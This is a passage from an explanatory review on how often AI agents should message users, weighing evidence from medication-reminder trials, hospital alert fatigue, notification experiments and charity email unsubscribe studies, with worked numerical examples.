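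*Bloom* (Jörke et al., 2025) did measure activity. In the study, 54 people received either an exercise app with a language model as a coach or a similar app without one. Over four weeks both groups became more active, with no significant difference between them. Those with the coach reported more enjoyment and a stronger belief that exercise was good for them. The third version of HeartSteps aims to change feelings like these, so they might lead to more activity later. The study was too short to tell, and too small to detect anything but a large difference in activity.

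*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* mentions a comparable result from before the current language models. A conversational AI coaching app did not lower blood pressure significantly more than an ordinary app, though its users became more confident that they could control their blood pressure. People may like a well-written message, or feel better for having read it, without doing anything differently. Readers' approval is better evidence than a count of openings because it shows that they valued the message, but it doesn't show that the message changed what they did.

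### Why openings cannot stand in for benefit

Of the messages in these trials, suggestions to walk have the best evidence of a direct effect on behaviour. Each was for one small action the reader could take at once, and they worked best early on and probably among people who were not already active. People had to remember advice about food until their next meal or shopping trip, and it led to searches but did not measurably change their recorded choices. Caring texts may reduce self-harm in people at high risk, but the outcomes that improved differed between trials.

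Unlike these apps, an agent can often do the task itself. If Dana replies "yes", her agent can request the lower price, whereas someone using a walking app still has to take the walk. Because the user has much less to do after reading the message, an agent's messages about practical matters could achieve more than health reminders do. The agent loses this advantage when it only passes on information or suggests a better habit.

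Counting openings can also understate how useful a message was. If a traveller reads her new gate number on the lock screen without opening the app, and the developer counts the message as ignored, the agent may learn to leave the number out next time.

Suppose Dana's developer tests two versions of its message about higher bills, each on 1,000 users. The first says there is news about the user's internet bill, and 400 people open the app. Most of them close it again, and 30 get a lower price. The second says the bill rose by $15 and offers to ask for the cheaper plan if the user replies "yes". Only 150 people open the app, but 90 get the lower price, most of them by replying to the notification. If the developer compared only how many people opened the app, it would choose the first version, even though that version saved money for a third as many people. To discover the mistake, it would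 have to check what both groups paid the following month.

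## How frequency and habituation change a message's effect

A reminder may become less effective with repetition. Most direct comparisons of reminder frequency come from trials of text messages that remind people to take HIV drugs, which patients need every day for life.

### Daily and weekly reminders

Pop-Eleches, Thirumurthy and colleagues (2011), in *Mobile Phone Technologies Improve Adherence to Antiretroviral Treatment in a Resource-Limited Setting*, followed 431 adults in rural Kenya for 48 weeks. All had started antiretroviral treatment within the previous three months, and each received a phone and a pill bottle that recorded every opening. Some got a text every day, some got one a week, and a comparison group got none.

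According to aidsmap's *Weekly text messages improve HIV drug adherence in Kenya*, 53% of people who received weekly texts took at least 90% of their doses, compared with 41% of those who received daily texts and 40% of the comparison group. Weekly texts also cut the share of people who at some point went more than two days without a dose, from 90% to 81%. People on the daily schedule received about 336 texts each, seven times as many as those on the weekly one, with no clear gain.

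Shah, Watson and Free (2019), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis in the effectiveness of mobile phone interventions*, recalculated the result for daily texts and found that the data are compatible with anything from 24% fewer to 35% more people reaching the 90% mark, so daily texts may have helped a little. It is unclear how the weekly texts worked, since six doses out of seven fell on days without one. They may have made people think about their treatment in general, but daily texts should have done that too, unless people stopped reading them. An average over 48 weeks can't show whether the daily texts helped only at first.

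Weekly texts don't always work either. In *The Cameroon Mobile Phone SMS (CAMPS) Trial* (Mbuagbaw, Thabane and colleagues, 2012), 101 HIV patients in Yaoundé received a weekly text for six months and 99 did not. At the end, 71% of the text group and 67% of the others rated their own adherence above 95%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Halfway through, about half of the text group rated their adherence that high, compared with two thirds of the others. Many of these patients had been on treatment for around two years, so they may already have had a routine that a text could not improve. The researchers also designed the trial to detect a rise of 20 percentage points, so it could have missed a gain as large as the one in Kenya.

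Even so, 91% of recipients said the texts had helped them remember their medicine. A developer relying on a user survey would have counted the texts as a success.

Some daily messages have worked. Shah and colleagues describe a 12-week trial in Virginia in which HIV patients answered daily texts about their doses, mood and drug use, and received replies based on their answers. Their pharmacy records improved by about 12 percentage points more than those of patients without the texts. *Effectiveness of M-Health Interventions to Improve Medication Adherence in People with Schizophrenia* (2026) describes a simpler approach, in which patients received the same one-sentence medication reminder every day for three months. Their scores on an adherence questionnaire improved by 1.0 point, compared with 0.7 without texts, and they were still ahead three months after the texts stopped.

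In a Boston trial with 23 people, some patients got texts that made their phone beep every 15 minutes until they replied. They took far more of their doses than patients with a beeper that sounded once. Both groups had a reminder at every dose, so the trial shows the value of a reminder that is hard to ignore. It is sometimes counted as another success for daily texts, but it does not show the value of daily contact.

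Other direct comparisons, if anything, favour more frequent messages. *The feasibility, acceptability, and preliminary impact of real-time monitors and SMS* (Musiimenta, Tumuhimbise and colleagues, 2023) compared daily, weekly and no texts among 63 tuberculosis patients in Uganda. The typical patient took 96% of doses with daily texts, 93% with weekly texts and 92% with none, but with about 20 patients in each group, the differences could be due to chance. A trial of weight-loss medication, described in *Adherence to Behavioral Weight Management* (2025), found that five texts a week improved adherence more than three did.

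### What the combined trials show

Reviews that pool many trials have not settled whether more frequent messages work better. Finitsis, Pellowski and Johnson (2014), in *Text Message Intervention Designs to Promote Adherence to Antiretroviral Therapy (ART)*, expected that they would, but texts sent less than daily raised the odds of good adherence by 46%, compared with 25% for daily texts. The difference was based on nine sets of results and was not statistically significant. Shah and colleagues, who reviewed 19 trials, judged the evidence on daily texts inconclusive. An analysis of 16 trials across several chronic diseases, summarized in *Deceptively Simple yet Profoundly Impactful* (2024), found that frequency made no difference.

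These reviews compare trials that differ in much more than frequency. Shah and colleagues point out that every text-message trial restricted to people who had been missing doses reported an improvement. Someone who already takes 95% of their pills has little to gain from reminders on any schedule, so a trial of daily messages among forgetful patients can easily show a larger improvement than a trial of weekly messages among careful patients.

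Whether people can reply may also matter more than how often they hear from the sender. *Effectiveness of mHealth on Adherence to Antiretroviral Therapy* (2023) combined six trials and found that texts raised the odds of good adherence by 76%, but when it analyzed two-way and one-way texts separately, only two-way texts had a significant effect. In a Kenyan trial from 2010, clinic staff texted patients once a week to ask how they were and contacted anyone who reported a problem or didn't answer within two days. *Text Messaging for Improving ART Adherence No Effects After 1 Year* reports that this program raised the share of patients with a suppressed virus by nine percentage points. The staff's follow-up may have helped more than the texts. An agent could offer similar follow-up because it can act on a reply.

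The trials give reason to doubt that sending more messages reliably achieves more, but they don't support a rule that weekly contact is best. A developer who wants to move from weekly to daily reminders should have to show that the six extra messages each week are worth reading.

### Reminders sent only after a missed dose

An agent could avoid most repetition by writing only when something seems to have gone wrong. Haberer, Musiimenta and colleagues (2016), in *Short message service (SMS) reminders and real-time adherence monitoring improve antiretroviral therapy*, tested this with 62 people starting HIV treatment in Uganda. Each had a pill container that sent a signal when opened. One group received daily texts for a month, then weekly texts for two months. After that, they received a text only if the container had sent no signal within two hours of the usual time. A second group received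 only these triggered texts for the full nine months, and a third group received no texts.

The group that began with scheduled texts took 91% of its doses, compared with 79% in each of the other groups. It also had about 40% fewer gaps of more than two days. The amount of virus in patients' blood did not differ significantly between the groups, though the trial was too small to test that properly.

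The triggered texts achieved surprisingly little, given that they were meant to reach people exactly when they needed a reminder. In interviews, some patients said the texts came too late, after they had gone to sleep. Also, 36% of all the texts in the trial went to people who had already opened the container, because its signal arrived late. Someone who gets a reminder for a pill they have just taken may trust the next one less. Dana's agent could make the same mistake if it reminded her about a bill she had paid that morning because the payment had not yet appeared in her account.

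From the fourth month, both groups that received texts were on the same triggered schedule, so the lead over the whole trial must come partly from the first three months. According to *Acceptability and Feasibility of Real-Time Antiretroviral Therapy Adherence Interventions in Rural Uganda*, participants said the texts made them feel cared about and helped them form a habit. Haberer and colleagues suggest that cutting back from daily to weekly texts may have avoided the habituation that daily texts could have caused in Kenya. This is plausible, but the trial had no group that received daily texts throughout, so it can't show that cutting back helped.

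Triggered texts have had mixed results elsewhere. They improved adherence in a Chinese trial, where patients also received counselling based on their pill records. In a South African trial with 230 people, they did not raise the overall share of doses taken, though Haberer and colleagues note that long gaps between doses became less common.

### A month of notifications in Drink Less

The HIV trials compare whole schedules, while a micro-randomized trial can track the effect of a single message from day to day. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) reports one such trial in Drink Less, an app for people in the UK who want to cut down on alcohol. At eight each evening for 30 days, the app randomly assigned each of 349 users to receive its standard message asking them to complete their drinks and mood diary (30% chance), one of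 30 new messages (30%), or no message (40%).

Users opened the app within the next hour on about 13% of evenings with a notification and 3.6% of evenings without one. After adjusting for differences between users and days, the researchers estimated that a notification made opening the app 3.5 times as likely (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 4.3). Every 100 notifications led to about nine extra openings within the hour, but closer to seven over 24 hours, because some people would have opened the app later anyway. The trial's diary entries were too patchy to show whether anyone drank less.

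The effect did not fade by a statistically significant amount. On the first day, a notification made opening the app 3.8 times as likely, and this ratio then shrank by an estimated 0.7% a day. But the data are compatible with anything from a 2.5% daily fall to a 1.2% daily rise, so over the month the ratio could have halved or risen by 40%. Halving would be a large loss. Because a ratio of one means no effect, a fall from 3.8 to 1.9 would remove more than two thirds of the extra openings, even if people opened the app as often as before without a notification.

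The uncertainty is this large because Bell and colleagues recruited only 598 users across the whole trial instead of the planned 2,000, partly because 40% of eligible users did not consent. The result does rule out a collapse like the one the trial was planned to detect, a fall of about 9% a day that would have left almost nothing by the end of the month. It is weak evidence against a slower decline.

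The ratio can also stay steady while notifications produce fewer extra openings. By day 23, 68% of the users in the trial had stopped using the app for at least a week. People who have stopped add no openings on evenings with or without a notification, so the ratio mostly reflects those who are still interested. Suppose notifications raise openings from 6% to 21% of evenings in the first week, and from 2% to 7% in the last. The ratio is 3.5 in both weeks, but extra openings per 100 notifications fall from 15 to 5.

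The researchers used two further groups to test whether notifications keep people using the app. One group of 120 users received the standard message daily at 11 a.m., and another of 97 received no notifications. Half the users had stopped using the app within 11 days in the daily group and within seven days in the group without notifications. Among the 349 users who received randomly chosen notifications, half had also stopped within 11 days. These differences were not significant, and by day 23 about two thirds to three quarters of each group had stopped.

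This looks like evidence that notifications bring people back for an evening without keeping them for longer. But Bell and colleagues had fewer than the 400 people they wanted in each of the two smaller groups, so the trial could have missed a benefit. It could equally have missed a harm, if the notifications made some users stay and others leave.

### Whether varied wording helps

New wording made no clear difference in Drink Less, though it should help if people tire of a message because it is always the same. Users opened the app after 12.2% of the new messages and 13.1% of the standard ones. Each new message recommended some part of the app, for example "Setting a doable goal can help you drink less." The new messages may not have seemed very varied, because every one claimed that something could help the user drink less.

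Variety may have slowed the decline. The standard message lost an estimated 1.1% of its effect a day, and the new ones lost 0.3%. The standard message also worked about 11% less well when the user had received a notification the day before, while the new messages worked as well as usual. All of these differences could easily be due to chance.

The HIV trials offer little more support for varying the messages. In Cameroon, the researchers rotated 11 messages and added seasonal greetings to hold people's attention, but the texts had no clear effect. In Kenya, half the texts said only "This is your reminder" and half added encouragement, which made no difference. The schizophrenia patients who improved had read the same sentence every day for three months.

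People do ask for varied messages. *Developing contents for a digital adherence tool*, a study of young HIV patients in Tanzania, cites earlier research in Peru in which participants suggested changing the text every day or week to avoid boredom. Varying messages may be worthwhile just to make them less boring, even if people don't respond more often.

Better evidence should come from the trial described in *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, whose results are due in 2027. Before each meal, the software randomly picks a neutral reminder, one about the money the person will lose by not logging, or one about how consistently they have logged so far. The researchers will test whether the reminders' effects change over 28 days. The trial does not randomly withhold reminders, so it can show which wording stays effective best but not whether any of them works better than no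 reminder.

A language model can easily phrase one reminder in thirty ways, but these trials give little reason to expect that the variety will help much. Dana may ignore a tenth reminder to stretch, however well it is worded, but a message that her departure gate has changed gives her information she doesn't have yet. The trials tested repeated requests to do the same thing, so they are a better guide to an agent's reminders and greetings than to its news. They probably overstate how quickly people would tire of an agent that has new information each time.

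### Telling habituation from its look-alikes

Habituation can wear off after a pause. It can happen even when every message is useful, whereas in alert fatigue people ignore alerts because so many earlier ones were useless. When a reminder's effect shrinks, at least three changes other than habituation could produce the same data, so a developer who assumes habituation and sends fewer reminders could be making a mistake.

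A reminder's effect may fade because the person has learned the task and no longer needs the reminder. They may also have lost interest in the goal, so a reminder makes no difference. Or the people who needed reminders may have left, without anyone's behavior changing. The earlier made-up example of the pill reminder shows how to tell these explanations apart. At the start, patients took the pill on 88% of evenings with a reminder and 78% of evenings without one. The table gives invented figures for a few months later, when the effect has almost disappeared.

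| What happened | With a reminder | Without a reminder | Effect of reminders after a two-week pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | 79% | 78% | Returns, at least partly |
| The task has been learned | 93% | 92% | Still small, and patients keep taking the pill |
| Interest in the goal has gone | 51% | 50% | Still small, and patients keep missing pills |
| Only keen users remain | 98% | 98% | Still none |

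The evenings without a reminder are the most informative. If people now take the pill on 92% of them, they no longer need the reminders and the agent can stop sending them. If the figure has dropped to 50%, fewer reminders won't help, and the agent might do better to ask whether the person still wants to pursue the goal. A developer who sends a reminder every evening can't distinguish either case from habituation, because they see only responses to reminders.

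The last row needs a different check, in which the developer follows the same people from the first day and counts those who leave. Suppose half the patients are keen and take the pill on 98% of evenings with or without a reminder, while the other half take it on 78% of evenings with a reminder and 58% without. The averages are the original 88% and 78%. If all the forgetful patients then delete the app, the effect among the remaining users falls to zero, although no individual has responded any differently.

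The most direct test of habituation is to pause the messages. The developer could stop reminders for a randomly chosen half of users for two weeks, then compare how the two groups respond when the reminders resume. Random selection matters because people's interest can revive for other reasons, such as a new year or a worrying visit to the doctor. None of the trials described here ran this test, so the decline in HeartSteps, for example, could reflect habituation or a loss of interest in walking.

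The evidence on whether reminders build lasting habits is mixed. Haberer's patients thought they had formed a habit, and the schizophrenia patients were still ahead after their texts ended. But *Digital interventions in medication adherence* (2025) concludes that the effects of text reminders tend to be short-lived or to end when the messages stop.

Some patients in an earlier study cited by the Tanzanian researchers worried that they would come to depend on their phones rather than learn to remember, and would miss doses if the phone failed. Dependence would also mislead a developer, because people who stop remembering by themselves take fewer pills on evenings without a reminder. That widens the gap between evenings with and without reminders, which makes the reminders look more effective.

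### Models of fading and recovery

If a message loses some of its effect with each use and regains it with rest, the best schedule depends on how fast each happens and on what an interruption costs. Suppose Dana has asked her agent to help her keep up some back exercises. Call the effect of the first reminder one unit, and suppose each daily reminder has 0.9 times the effect of the one before. The second is worth 0.9 units, the third 0.81, and the thirtieth about 0.05. Over 30 days they add up to

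1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁹ = (1 − 0.9³⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 9.6 units

Four weekly reminders, if each recovers fully in between, are worth four units. Daily reminders do more than twice as much good in total, but they need 26 more interruptions to add 5.6 units. The weekly schedule is therefore better if each interruption does more than about 0.21 units of harm (5.6 divided by 26). If a fresh reminder is worth ten minutes to Dana, this threshold is about two minutes per message. Daily reminders are better for her if she glances at each for half a minute, but not if each takes away five minutes of concentration.

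The agent could also send daily reminders for two weeks and then stop, since by the fifteenth day a reminder provides only 0.23 units of benefit. This schedule can do better than the other two. The table shows the total benefit minus the cost, in units, for three possible costs per message.

| Schedule | Messages | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.25 | Cost 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily for 30 days | 30 | 6.6 | 2.1 | −2.4 |
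| Daily for 14 days, then none | 14 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Weekly | 4 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Stopping after two weeks is the best choice at the middle value for the burden of an interruption, and close to the best at the other two. It is therefore a sensible default for a developer who doesn't know how much an interruption burdens the user. It also resembles the schedule that worked in Uganda, which switched from daily texts to weekly ones.

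The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If each reminder keeps 95% of the previous one's effect, the thirty daily reminders total 15.7 units and the break-even harm per interruption rises from 0.21 to 0.45. The example also assumes that a reminder's effect recovers fully in a week but not at all overnight. If each night restores a tenth of the lost effect, daily reminders level off at about half their original strength and total about 18 units. Weekly reminders are then better only if each interruption does more than about 0.56 units of harm. A developer choosing between schedules therefore has to measure recovery as well as decline.

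Software can try to learn how quickly each person habituates to messages and how quickly they recover. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) models each type of message as having a hidden state that changes when the system sends the message and changes back when it doesn't. The expected benefit depends on this state and on how well that type of message works in general. The software estimates both from people's responses, then chooses among the options at random, favoring those more likely to be the best at that moment.

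Li and colleagues also keep every option's probability between a minimum and a maximum so that researchers can still measure the average effect of each message. The minimum also keeps the system sending a reminder occasionally after a bad week, which is the only way to detect that the reminder has become effective again. Their method lost less of the achievable benefit than existing methods did on data from two earlier micro-randomized trials, one about physical activity and one about bipolar disorder. This suggests that the model is useful, but the model assumes a particular pattern of fading and recovery, and the result doesn't test whether people follow that pattern.

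The model also gives each type of message its own state, so sending one type never wears out another. An agent's developer can't assume this, and these trials, like HeartSteps, can't test it. If Dana tires of all the agent's messages, not just reminders to stretch, the break-even cost of 0.21 units favors daily reminders too much, because it doesn't count how they reduce her attention to everything else the agent sends.

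## Ignored alerts and opt-outs as evidence of harm

A user who gets too many useless messages may stop reading them or turn them off. Either way, they may miss the next important message. Hospitals offer the most evidence about people who stop reading. Their prescribing software regularly warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies, and doctors usually can't turn the warnings off.

### How often clinicians override alerts

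A clinician can accept an alert, for example by choosing another drug, or override it and continue. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

A doctor who overrides an alert about a drug combination hasn't necessarily ignored it, and may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Across the reviewed studies, experts judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show that patients came to harm.

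But some overrides are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts. The researchers sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. They judged 68% appropriate, but the other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. Clinicians who override less often may make fewer such mistakes.

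Even alerts about the most serious risks can be mostly false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. The software didn't use patient data such as heart-rhythm measurements, and one combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused half of all the alerts. An agent's false alarms could likewise come mostly from one bad rule, which a developer could find by counting the false alarms by cause.

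*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who get used to dismissing false alerts may overlook true ones. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and in some hospitals they disabled alarms altogether.

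### Too many alerts, or too much of the same alert?

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians stop accepting alerts. One is overload, in which people have too much to process and can't pick out the alerts that matter. The other is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. A developer should remove useless alerts if the cause is overload, but changing an alert's appearance or retiring old alerts might help if the cause is desensitization.

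Over three and a half years, 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts, so being busy doesn't seem to explain the overrides. But acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who would have accepted 20 out of 100 would accept 14. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of alerts that were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the alert about the same patient that year.

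Repeats made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts. After overriding a first reminder, clinicians overrode 88% of the repeats, and for drug alerts they overrode 99.9%. This may reflect consistent judgment rather than fatigue, but either way the repeats rarely changed their response. If Dana has declined her agent's offer to negotiate her internet bill, a second offer is unlikely to help unless the price has changed.

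The study found little sign of desensitization. Only one of six newly introduced reminders lost its effect after an early peak. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, and acceptance probably fell because many had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a very small sample, and these clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may never have given a new one their full attention. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

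The link between volume and acceptance doesn't prove cause either. Clinicians who get more reminders tend to have sicker patients and may have better reasons to override them, though the analysis tried to adjust for this. An earlier review of override rates found no relationship with alert volume across studies. Stronger evidence comes from a randomized trial, described by Ancker and colleagues, that sent messages to health workers by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week reduced the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. Recall doesn't show that workers acted on a message, but they can't act later on a warning they have forgotten.

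### What happens when hospitals send fewer alerts

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital system that removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month. Prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests that the removed alerts had little effect. In the study's survey of physicians, 76% found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by their number and 55% admitted to dismissing alerts unread. Removing useless alerts saves these doctors time, but the prescribing result doesn't show that they paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

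After another hospital retired irrelevant alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to a study that Ancker and colleagues cite. However, the rate could fall that much without pharmacists paying more attention. Suppose they override 930 of 1,000 alerts and accept 70. If the hospital removes 500 of the alerts they override, they will still accept the same 70 and override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%. To show that pharmacists pay more attention, a hospital would have to compare how they respond to the same important alerts before and after the cut.

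Alerts can stay effective when they give doctors new information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings that a patient's genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 96% of alerts for patients who had never had such a painkiller, but only 40% for those who had. This suggests that clinicians were using what they knew about the patient rather than dismissing alerts by reflex. The alerts were also rare, so it's unclear whether their relevance or their low volume did more to keep acceptance high.

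Doctors who complain about some alerts may still want others. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one doctor complained about alerts that appeared on opening a patient's chart for some other purpose, but wanted a single alert when all the blood tests ordered for a patient were back, because doctors spend so much of the day thinking about those tests. That alert would take some attention, but it would also save the doctor from checking repeatedly.

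### Why a good detector can send mostly false alarms

An agent can be accurate and still send mostly useless messages, because users rarely need one. An agent that decides every half hour whether to message its user makes 1,000 decisions in about three weeks. Suppose the user needs a message in 20 of those cases. If the agent detects 90% of those needs but also sends a message in 5% of the other 980 cases, it will send 18 useful messages and 49 useless ones.

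The agent makes the right choice at 95% of decision points, yet 73% of its messages are false alarms. The table shows how the share of false alarms changes with the agent's accuracy and the number of real needs.

| Real needs per 1,000 decision points | Needs detected | False-alarm rate | Useful messages | Useless messages | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
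| 20 | 100% | 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 20 | 90% | 15% | 18 | 147 | 11% |
| 20 | 60% | 1% | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |

The mix of useful and useless messages depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and hardly changes even if the agent detects every need. The 15% false-alarm rate is roughly how often PASK's model offered help on turns that needed none. An agent can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but it will then miss more real needs. In the fourth row, it sends 39 fewer useless messages than in the first, but also six fewer useful ones. Whether this is better for Dana depends on how important those six were, such as whether one was about a cancelled flight.

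The last row shows why a benchmark can make an agent look better than it will be in use. If users need help in half the test cases, the same detector will send 450 useful messages and 25 useless ones per 1,000 cases, so 95% of its messages will be useful. A developer needs to know how often users need help on ordinary days before drawing conclusions from a test score.

A stream of messages may still be worth sending if only 27% of them are useful. In the earlier example, where an interruption takes Dana half a minute, the threshold was 21%. But that calculation assumes that she reads every message. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it turns out to be worthwhile. If Dana responded to 27% of her agent's messages and couldn't tell which were useful, she would act on only about five of the 18. Putting the news in the notification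 would help her pick out the useful messages and dismiss false alarms faster.

### Reminders that raised both gifts and unsubscribes

Unlike most doctors who receive alerts, people on a mailing list can opt out. *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) reports an experiment on how reminders affect that decision, run with DanChurchAid, a large Danish charity. In 2013 the charity emailed 17,391 past donors to ask for a gift. A week later it sent a reminder to a random half of them, except those who had already given or unsubscribed.

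Of the 8,692 people who got only the first email, 30 gave (0.35%) and 186 unsubscribed (2.14%). Of the 8,699 in the reminder group, 46 gave (0.53%) and 318 unsubscribed (3.67%). The reminder group had 16 more donors and 132 more unsubscribes, or about eight extra unsubscribes for each extra donor. The increase in gifts was only marginally significant, while the increase in unsubscribes was far too large to be due to chance. Since the charity chose at random who got the reminder, the reminder must have caused most or all of the extra unsubscribes.

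A second experiment, in 2015, tested whether people unsubscribe because of the emails they expect to receive. The charity emailed three groups of about 14,500 people and told all of them that it usually wrote once a month. It told one group that it would send only one email in the next three months, and another that a donor would add a meal for a poor child to each gift made in response to the next email. In the first three days, 71 people in the comparison group unsubscribed, against 44 of those promised fewer emails and 52 of those promised the meals. Donations did not differ between the groups.

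The promise of fewer emails clearly reduced opt-outs at first, but it may only have delayed them. When the charity wrote again a month later, 70 people opted out in the comparison group, 90 in the group promised fewer emails and 97 in the group promised meals. The totals over both emails were nearly the same, at 141, 134 and 149. A developer who promises annoyed users fewer messages should check how many remain after the next few messages, as well as how many stay that day.

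### Putting a price on annoyance

Damgaard and Gravert used the second experiment to estimate how much each email annoyed people. In their model, an email annoys the reader but also reminds them of a cause they may want to support. People unsubscribe when they expect the annoyance to outweigh the value of future reminders. The researchers estimated that value from several years of donation records, then worked out how annoying an email had to be for the model to match the observed unsubscribe rate of 0.5%.

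The result was 12.95 kroner ($2.35) per email, about three minutes' pay at the average Danish wage. That is six times the half minute in Dana's example, probably because it includes guilt as well as reading time. *Reminder emails increase the number of donations, but…* (Jensby, 2017) quotes Damgaard as saying that being on a mailing list "carries a cost" and exposes people to pressure and guilt. The figure is not an estimate for agents, because a bill alert should cause less guilt than an appeal for poor children, though a reminder to exercise may come closer.

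The price also depends on the model's assumptions that every email is equally annoying to everyone and that people look a year ahead when they decide whether to stay. If they look only a few months ahead, the estimate is lower. Damgaard told Jensby that people make a quick assessment each time, which suggests they may not look a full year ahead.

*A decade of nudging* (Damgaard, 2020) gives the final results, in which an email left the average recipient 1.50 kroner better off. This average combines a gain of about 1,190 kroner for each of the few who gave, mostly from the satisfaction of giving, with a loss of 12.95 kroner for everyone else. According to the abstract of the published article, *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2018), ignoring the annoyance would have overstated the benefit to donors tenfold.

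The 2016 version estimated an average loss of 1.69 kroner. It used the same price for annoyance as the later version but valued the gain to each giver at only 723 kroner. Whether the emails did more good than harm therefore depends on the value of that gain, which is very hard to measure. It is much clearer that nearly all recipients lost a little so that a few could gain a lot. When an agent sends 18 useful messages and 49 useless ones to the same person, the person who is annoyed also gets the benefit.

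### Why short tests favour more messages

The benefit of a message usually comes at once, while the loss from an opt-out builds up over months. DanChurchAid's email raised about 3 kroner per person contacted. Damgaard reports that the charity could expect to lose between 1.75 and 5.27 kroner in later gifts from people who unsubscribed, depending on how much less it valued future money. The net result ranged from a gain of 1.33 kroner to a loss of 2.19, but a test that ended after a week would have measured only the money raised. The long-run loss is uncertain, because in the 2016 version the drop in giving after people unsubscribed was not statistically significant.

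An agent's developer could make the same mistake. Suppose one version of an agent messages users every day. Each week it helps 10% of the users who still receive its messages, and 2% of them turn it off. Another version messages users twice a week, helps 8% and loses 0.3%. If each starts with 1,000 users, the daily version helps 100 people in the first week and the twice-weekly version helps 80, so the daily version would look better in a one-month test. By week 14 the twice-weekly version helps more people each week because it has kept more of its users. After about seven months it is ahead in total, and over a full year it has helped about 19% more.

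Sending fewer messages doesn't always reduce engagement, even in the short term. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram switched from favouring notifications that people were likely to click to favouring those that made the most difference to what people did. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day may click every notification but would have opened the app anyway. The new method sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement did not decline. But this doesn't show whether users were happier or turned off fewer notifications over the following year.

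### Opt-out rates in trials

Health trials report opt-out rates that differ enormously. The table sets two of them beside the first Danish experiment.

| Source | Messages | People who opted out |
|---|---|---|
| Damgaard and Gravert | One email asking for a gift | 186 of 8,692 (2.1%) |
| Damgaard and Gravert | The same email and one reminder | 318 of 8,699 (3.7%) |
| Bermon and colleagues | Monthly texts about the study for a year | 10 of 468 (2.1%) |
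| Bermon and colleagues | The monthly texts and texts about heart medication, daily at first and later weekly | 6 of 462 (1.3%) |
| Steinberg and colleagues | Daily texts for six months that asked for a reply | 8 of 26 (31%) |

*Efficacy and Safety of Text Messages Targeting Adherence to Cardiovascular Medications* (Bermon, Uribe and colleagues, 2021) tested texts meant to help heart patients in Colombia take their medicine. Patients who got these texts were no more likely to reply "stop" than patients who got only a monthly message about the study. But after a year the texts had not measurably improved cholesterol, blood pressure or adherence. A developer who judged the texts by opt-outs alone would have considered them a success.

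Some patients may have left without replying "stop". The researchers lost contact with 71 people in the group that got the medication texts and 54 in the other group, many more than the 16 who replied "stop". The difference between the groups could be due to chance. The researchers had told patients that the texts were one-way and that nobody expected a reply, so some may not have thought of answering "stop".

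The high rate comes from *Daily Text Messaging for Weight Control Among Racial and Ethnic Minority Women* (Steinberg, Levine and colleagues, 2013). Every morning the women received a text prompting them to report on goals such as the number of steps they had walked. Eight of the 26 asked to stop, for reasons that included the price of texting, a change of phone service and loss of interest. Only some of these reasons concern the messages themselves, and with 26 people the rate is very uncertain. But a higher rate is not surprising, because replying to a message every day takes more effort than just reading one.

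The Danish rates also follow only one or two emails, while the Colombian rates cover a whole year. In the 2015 Danish experiment, 0.49% of the comparison group unsubscribed after a single email. If that rate stayed constant, twelve monthly emails would lose about 6% of the list, and 365 daily messages would lose more than 80%. In practice the rate should fall, because the most annoyed people leave first. A developer who reports an unsubscribe rate should say whether it is per message, per month or per year.

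### What a low opt-out rate can hide

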